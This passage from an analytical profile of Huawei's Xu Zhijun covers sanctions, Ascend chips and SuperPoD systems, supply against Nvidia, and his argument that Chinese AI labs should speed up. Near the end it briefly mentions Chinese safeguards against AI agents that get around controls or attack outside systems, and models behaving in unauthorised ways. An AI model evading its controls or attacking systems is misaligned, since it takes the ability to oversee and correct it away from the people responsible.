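At the analyst summit in April 2021, Xu blamed the sanctions for the worldwide chip shortage, arguing that they had frightened companies into stockpiling. A profile of Xu published with *Huawei Connect 2018 Day 1 Keynote Live* records his warning that "unwarranted U.S. sanctions" could set off a global economic crisis. Stockpiling probably made the shortage worse, but the pandemic had also raised demand for computers and disrupted production, so the sanctions were at most one cause among several.

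Xu talked mainly about the damage to Huawei and its suppliers, while the Department of Commerce's case mainly concerned Huawei's conduct and American security. The sanctions could do the damage he described even if the department's reasons for them were sound.

In a calmer message at the end of 2022, Xu wrote that Huawei had come out of crisis mode and that the restrictions were now normal conditions for its business. Three months later, at the annual results conference, he called 2023 "crucial to Huawei's sustainable survival and development", according to the same profile. He also predicted that China's semiconductor industry would save itself and become self-reliant.

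### The 2024 keynote

In a keynote at Huawei Connect on 19 September 2024, Xu said he expected the American sanctions on AI chips to last and Chinese chip manufacturing to stay behind for a long time. He concluded that China could rely only on computing power built with the process nodes available to it. He proposed designing computing, storage and networking together and linking many processors into large systems, which Huawei later sold as SuperPoDs and SuperClusters. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Rotating Chairman Xu Zhijun* gives an unofficial translation of the keynote.

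Xu told reporters in 2026 that research on this approach had begun before the sanctions, according to a summary of the session on the Chinese news site 中国经济网 (China Economic Net). The 2018 keynote partly supports his account, because he announced the 1,024-chip cluster seven months before the US added Huawei to the Entity List. But Huawei thought the chips it was joining then were the fastest in the world, while after 2020 it needed large systems to make up for weaker chips.

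Linking processors helps Huawei make up for weak chips, but it doesn't increase the number of chips that China's factories produce. If a Huawei chip does half the work of a competitor's, Huawei needs at least twice as many for the same job, and more if they lose time communicating. It must also power and cool them all.

The keynote also contained advice that seemed to go against Huawei's interests. Xu acknowledged that the rush to build AI computing was good for Huawei as a supplier, then told companies that many of them should not join it. He gave three reasons:

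- AI servers need far more power and cooling than ordinary ones, so a company's data centre may soon be too small or stand partly empty.
- New hardware comes out every one or two years, and a company that adds it gradually ends up training models on a mixture of old and new processors.
- Few companies have staff who can maintain such systems.

Mixed hardware is a problem because processors that train a model together have to wait for one another. If old and new processors get equal shares of a step, and the new ones finish in one second while the old ones take two, the new ones are idle half the time. A company can give the old ones less work, but that makes the system harder to manage.

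Xu also advised most companies against training their own foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular tasks. Training one took tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), months or years of work, and experts who were hard to find. Many jobs also did not need a very large model. Xu said a few billion parameters were enough for predicting rainfall or improving drug molecules, and tens of billions for customer service or writing code.

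For companies without these resources, he recommended cloud services and described Huawei's at length. He said Huawei Cloud had trained models with hundreds of billions of parameters for 40 days without interruption. Customers who followed his advice might buy fewer Ascend servers but would pay Huawei for cloud computing. Renting out computing also suited Huawei, which was short of chips, because several customers can take turns using the same processors.

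Xu had a commercial interest in advising companies to rent computing power, but the advice suits a company that trains a model only twice a year, which would waste most of the money it spent on its own cluster. Renting makes less sense for a company that keeps its processors busy all day, as a popular AI service does, or one that cannot let its data leave the building. Xu tried to address the concern about data with isolated cloud systems and layers of security, but the customer would still depend on Huawei's prices and supply.

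His advice on foundation models has held up better. Most Chinese models were open source by 2026, as he said in the session that 中国经济网 summarised, so a company could adapt an existing one instead of paying to train its own. It also did not need to use Pangu, the family of models that Huawei was promoting in 2024.

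## Spokesman for Huawei's AI computing, 2025 and 2026

Xu's 2024 keynote proposed large linked systems but gave few details. A year later, in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), he announced the products, with specifications and dates. He defended the plan in an interview that week and again on 17 September 2026, when he and Liao Heng, chief scientist of HiSilicon, took questions from reporters. 中国经济网 (China Economic Net) published an edited summary of the 2026 session.

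### Many weaker chips instead of a few strong ones

Xu's argument has four steps:

1. Progress in AI depends on computing power.
2. Huawei can use only the process nodes available in mainland China, which will stay behind for a long time.
3. Huawei's individual chips will therefore trail Nvidia's.
4. AI work divides well among many processors, so Huawei can make up the difference by linking more of them into one computer.

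The Chinese company DeepSeek had cast doubt on the need for so much computing power in January 2025, when it released a strong model trained with much less of it. Xu acknowledged the saving, but replied that artificial general intelligence and AI for the physical world would still need enormous amounts. DeepSeek's later experience supports him. When it released a preview of its V4 models in April 2026, it said a shortage of high-end computing limited how much use V4-Pro could handle. It expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 SuperPoDs in volume, according to 郑 (2026), in *华为Atlas 950真机即将亮相WAIC 国产算力迎来超节点时代？*

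Xu has been less consistent about how far Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's. He told Sun in 2025 that a single Ascend had "slightly lower" computing power than an Nvidia chip and used a bit more electricity. But in his keynote that month, he compared the planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD with Nvidia's NVL144, a system due at about the same time. Huawei's machine would have 56.8 times as many processors but only 6.7 times the computing power, so each Ascend would have about an eighth of the computing power of an Nvidia processor.

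"You use five chips? I can use ten," Xu said in the interview. He would need about 42, based on the keynote's figures. He blames Chinese manufacturing for the gap and says Huawei's chip designs have no problems.

### How UnifiedBus joins the cabinets

The machines in a SuperPoD share one system of memory addresses, so a processor can reach data in another cabinet almost as if the data were in its own memory. A SuperCluster connects several SuperPoDs more loosely, over a network, and software divides the work among them. Huawei's first large SuperPoD, the Atlas 900 A3 of March 2025, links up to 384 Ascend 910C chips.

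In 2026 Xu used Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 processors in one cabinet, to illustrate that moving data between cabinets is the hard part. Data travels at 1.8 terabytes a second (TB/s) inside the NVL72 cabinet but at only 0.2 TB/s between cabinets. Huawei's UnifiedBus carries up to 0.8 TB/s between cabinets, which is up to four times as fast. On these figures, Nvidia has the advantage when a job fits in one cabinet, and Huawei is more competitive when a job needs many, as training a large model does.

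Nvidia uses one protocol inside the cabinet and another outside, and Liao said that converting between them adds a delay of at least a microsecond or so. UnifiedBus uses a single protocol throughout and, he said, passes data from one level to the next in about 0.15 microseconds.

Copper cables are fast but can connect two cabinets at most, according to Xu. Optical fibre reaches much further, but its components fail more often. To address this, Huawei redesigned those components and made the protocol detect a fault and switch paths within hundreds of nanoseconds. In 2026 it also introduced Hi-ONE, a part that converts electrical signals to light about 5 centimetres from the processor, compared with about 5 millimetres in a competing design. Xu said the longer distance cuts the cost by nearly 40%, and that a failed optical part no longer ruins the whole AI chip.

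Xu calls the architecture behind these systems Peerium. It connects processors, memory and storage as equals, rather than having a central processor direct the other components as in a conventional server. It organises work by nested BSP (bulk synchronous parallel). In BSP, processors calculate, exchange results and wait for one another before the next round. Nesting applies this pattern to groups within larger groups. Xu said this could make a million processors work as one computer, but the largest system he described was a cluster of 256,000 chips that Huawei was still deploying and testing.

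The best outside support is for the much smaller 384-chip system. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which Sun quotes, judged that Huawei's chips were a generation behind but the complete system was a generation ahead of what Nvidia and AMD were selling.

For bigger systems, Huawei relies on a simulation. According to the company text in 财经网, building a 100,000-chip cluster from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips, rather than from eight-chip servers, multiplies by 2.75 the share of the chips' theoretical speed that training uses. Huawei also says there that communication takes more than 40% of training time in conventional clusters, but eliminating a 40% delay would make training only 1.67 times as fast. The simulation must therefore include a much longer delay or other savings, and Huawei does not explain which.

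Xu has described the strategy as both a necessity and the future of the industry. In 2025 he said research on UnifiedBus began in 2019 and linked it to Huawei's loss of access to advanced process nodes. He also told Sun that innovation is "sometimes forced". In 2026 he predicted that everyone would adopt the same approach within a few years. Huawei published the UnifiedBus 2.0 specifications so that other companies could build compatible products, and Xu said most downloads came from Silicon Valley. The downloads show that engineers there are interested in the protocol, but not that their companies have adopted it.

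### The 2025 roadmap a year later

Xu's roadmap gave computing power in petaflops (PFLOPS) and exaflops (EFLOPS). One exaflop is 1,000 petaflops. The figures below are for FP8, a format that stores numbers in eight bits. The right-hand column comes from 财经网, Huawei (2026) and Xu's answers to reporters.

| Product | Xu's plan, September 2025 | Position, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, mainly for inference | First quarter of 2026 | On the market in modest numbers |
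| Ascend 950DT, mainly for training | Fourth quarter of 2026 | In testing; volume supply at the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Up to 8,192 chips, 8 EFLOPS; fourth quarter of 2026 | In commercial use, according to Huawei |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster | Over 520,000 chips; fourth quarter of 2026 | 256,000-chip cluster in deployment and testing |
| Ascend 960 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, 960PR in the third |
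| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | Up to 15,488 chips, 30 EFLOPS; fourth quarter of 2027 | Atlas 960E announced, with up to 4,096 chips and 8 EFLOPS |

Xinhua's *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026) reported that the maximum had risen from 1,024 chips in the previous generation, the Atlas 950, to 4,096. Xu had promised 8,192 for the Atlas 950. The machine that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, in 16 cabinets of 64, but 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) gave 8,192 as the limit for the same product. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gave the same limit in October. Huawei (2025) had explained from the start that customers could expand the system 64 chips at a time. The figures of 1,024 and 8,192 therefore describe different configurations of the Atlas 950, and Huawei has shown only the smaller one.

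It is harder to tell what happened to the Atlas 960. Xu said in 2026 that only the timing of the 960 had changed, not its specifications. He seems to have meant the chip, since he went on to discuss its memory. His claim fits the figures, since he had promised 2 PFLOPS per chip and 4,096 such chips give about 8 EFLOPS, the total Huawei announced. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives the same total.

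The SuperPoD may have changed even though the chip did not. The "E" in 960E suggests a separate, smaller model, and the 15,488-chip version was not due until the end of 2027. Some reports still gave the old number in September 2026. Jin (2026), in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*, listed 15,488 chips and 220 cabinets, but these figures match Xu's 2025 keynote and may just repeat it. Huawei's announcement of the 960E does not mention a larger version. The most likely explanation is that Huawei has released a smaller configuration first, but it has not confirmed that the original will follow.

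The difference matters because Xu's case depends on making many chips work as one computer. The 960E has about a quarter of the chips he promised for the Atlas 960, and no more computing power than a full Atlas 950. Huawei says it can still connect 960Es into clusters of 512,000 chips, or a million with a different network layout, but the chips in a cluster are less tightly connected than those within a single 960E.

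Huawei has moved the 960DT forward by three quarters, but the 950DT, the training chip before it, may not reach customers in volume until early 2027. Huawei says the Atlas 950 is already in large-scale commercial use, whereas Xu said that SuperPoDs with the 950DT were still in testing. Both statements can be true if the systems already sold use the 950PR, but customers who want to train models are still waiting for the 950DT.

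### Demand, supply and Nvidia

Xu told reporters in 2026 that Huawei was selling every Ascend chip it could make and still fell far short of Chinese demand. It therefore had no plans for a broad expansion abroad. Shilov (2026) treated this as a retreat in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Xu said that Chinese customers come first and that small quantities go to foreign buyers who cannot get chips elsewhere or insist on a second supplier.

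DeepSeek, a customer, confirmed the shortage in its comments on V4-Pro, which matters because a seller may exaggerate a shortage to make its product look popular. The success of the newest chips is less certain. Xu predicted that developers would train many models on the 950DT from 2027, but he based this on test results that he described only as very good.

Huawei is also delivering its older 384-chip SuperPoDs in growing numbers. It had deployed more than 300 by September 2025, over 750 by July 2026 and over 1,000 by September 2026. If each had all 384 chips, together they would contain at least 384,000.

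Xu believes Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China, though he said Nvidia's share was hard to measure and he was going by the sales Huawei could count. He is probably right. 李 (2026) reported in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒* that the research firm TrendForce expected Chinese makers together to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server chip market in 2026. That would leave just over 20% for all foreign companies, and Huawei is the largest domestic supplier. But its lead is weak evidence that customers prefer its chips. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) attributes Huawei's large share directly to the US export controls that keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

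Outside estimates of production are much less favourable. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory placed close to the chip, and Huawei has too little of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

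The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly finds that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. The article argues for keeping export controls, so its author has a stake in the finding, but Epoch AI's figures are consistent with it.

The shortage matters more because Xu's strategy uses so many chips. Each Huawei chip does an eighth of the work of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei needs eight times as many to match it, and memory for all of them.

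Xu expects supply and demand to balance worldwide around 2029 and "a little" later in China. He said makers of memory and optical modules could charge high prices only because the whole industry had failed to prepare for the AI boom. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that China's shortage will get worse because demand is growing exponentially. Nvidia sells worldwide, so comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's cannot show when China will meet its own needs. Still, if Huawei's output in 2028 is about 1% of Nvidia's, a balance in China soon after 2029 would require much faster growth, large contributions from other Chinese makers, or more imports.

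In 2025 Xu said the Atlas 950 SuperCluster would have 1.3 times the computing power of xAI's Colossus, then the world's largest cluster. But TechRadar's *Huawei throws massive 1-million NPU gauntlet at Nvidia and AMD* pointed out that xAI was already building Colossus 2, which would almost certainly be bigger than Huawei's cluster.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI based the estimate on satellite images, the site's cooling equipment, company disclosures, and the supply and efficiency of the chips. It projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. The SuperCluster that Xu promised for late 2026 would have the equivalent of about 265,000, far more than Epoch AI expects at Horinger, though a customer could build one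 elsewhere.

### Self-sufficiency and free markets

Xu says China must become self-sufficient in chips and in the whole supply chain behind them. In 2026 he argued that daily life and work in an industrial country of 1.4 billion people depend on chips, and that China cannot rely on suppliers who sell it a chip one day and refuse the next. He would accept less advanced chips to end that worry. Asked later in the session how China and the United States should cooperate on AI, he said that Chinese business leaders wanted peace and did not want governments to interfere in market competition. He said companies should be free to sell around the world and win customers with better products.

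A company can prefer open trade and still want a domestic supplier in case a foreign government cuts it off, as happened to Huawei. That precaution requires only enough capacity to get through a cut-off, but Xu wants the entire chain to be Chinese. He also expects the government to help bring that about, which would probably involve subsidies or pressure on buyers. His objection to government interference would then apply to Chinese as well as American policy.

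American controls cut Huawei off from its best manufacturer but also removed much of its strongest competition in China. If Washington lifted the controls, Xu's two wishes would conflict, because a free market would let Chinese companies go back to Nvidia.

### His reply to calls for slower AI development

By September 2026, some American AI companies were calling for slower development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted time for safeguards to catch up. When a reporter asked for Huawei's view, Xu gave an answer that amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

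- American labs have more computing power, and only they know how far their models have advanced.
- They may therefore perceive risks that Chinese labs do not.
- AI companies must balance development against the control of risk.
- For now, Chinese labs should speed up, until they can perceive those risks too.

The Chinese summary and Reuters' English quotations differ in ways that affect the argument. In Reuters' version, Chinese developers "cannot" perceive the risks and may need to speed up "to the level that they could also feel the risks", which makes it sound as if the purpose of speeding up were to perceive danger. According to the Chinese summary, people in China may not feel the risks strongly, but China should still speed up, and once it really feels the risks, it may come to share the American labs' view.

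The Chinese version is therefore firmer about speeding up but more open to slowing down later. It also includes a remark that Chinese models are mostly open source, so outsiders can see how advanced they are. The Chinese text is an edited summary and Reuters quotes only part of the answer, so neither is a full record.

In comments to the *Wall Street Journal*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because AI is advancing faster there (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). This supports what Xu said about perception but not his recommendation, since someone who cannot see a danger has as much reason to investigate as to go faster.

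Chinese labs also have ways to learn about risks without first building equally powerful models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had promised that week to regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Chinese regulators evidently thought they knew enough to start, since China was already drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. Its wider safeguards covered agents that get around controls or attack outside systems.

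In Xu's defence, a published account of an incident is no substitute for studying the model involved, and a lab with weaker models may be unable to reproduce the problem. Chinese researchers may also distrust warnings from competitors who would benefit if China slowed down. These are good reasons to want more access to American findings and more safety testing in China, but weaker reasons to speed up, because a lab that waits to experience a danger may find it only after releasing the model. That mistake is harder to correct if the release is open-source, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

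Xu also has a commercial interest, because labs that develop faster need more computing power and Huawei sells it. In September 2026 Huawei could already sell everything it made, so this interest was not pressing, but it will matter more if supply catches up, as he predicts. On the day Reuters published his remarks, the American congressman Ro Khanna asked Chinese labs to help pace the development of the most advanced AI. Xu's answer implies that they should do so only after they are closer to the American frontier.
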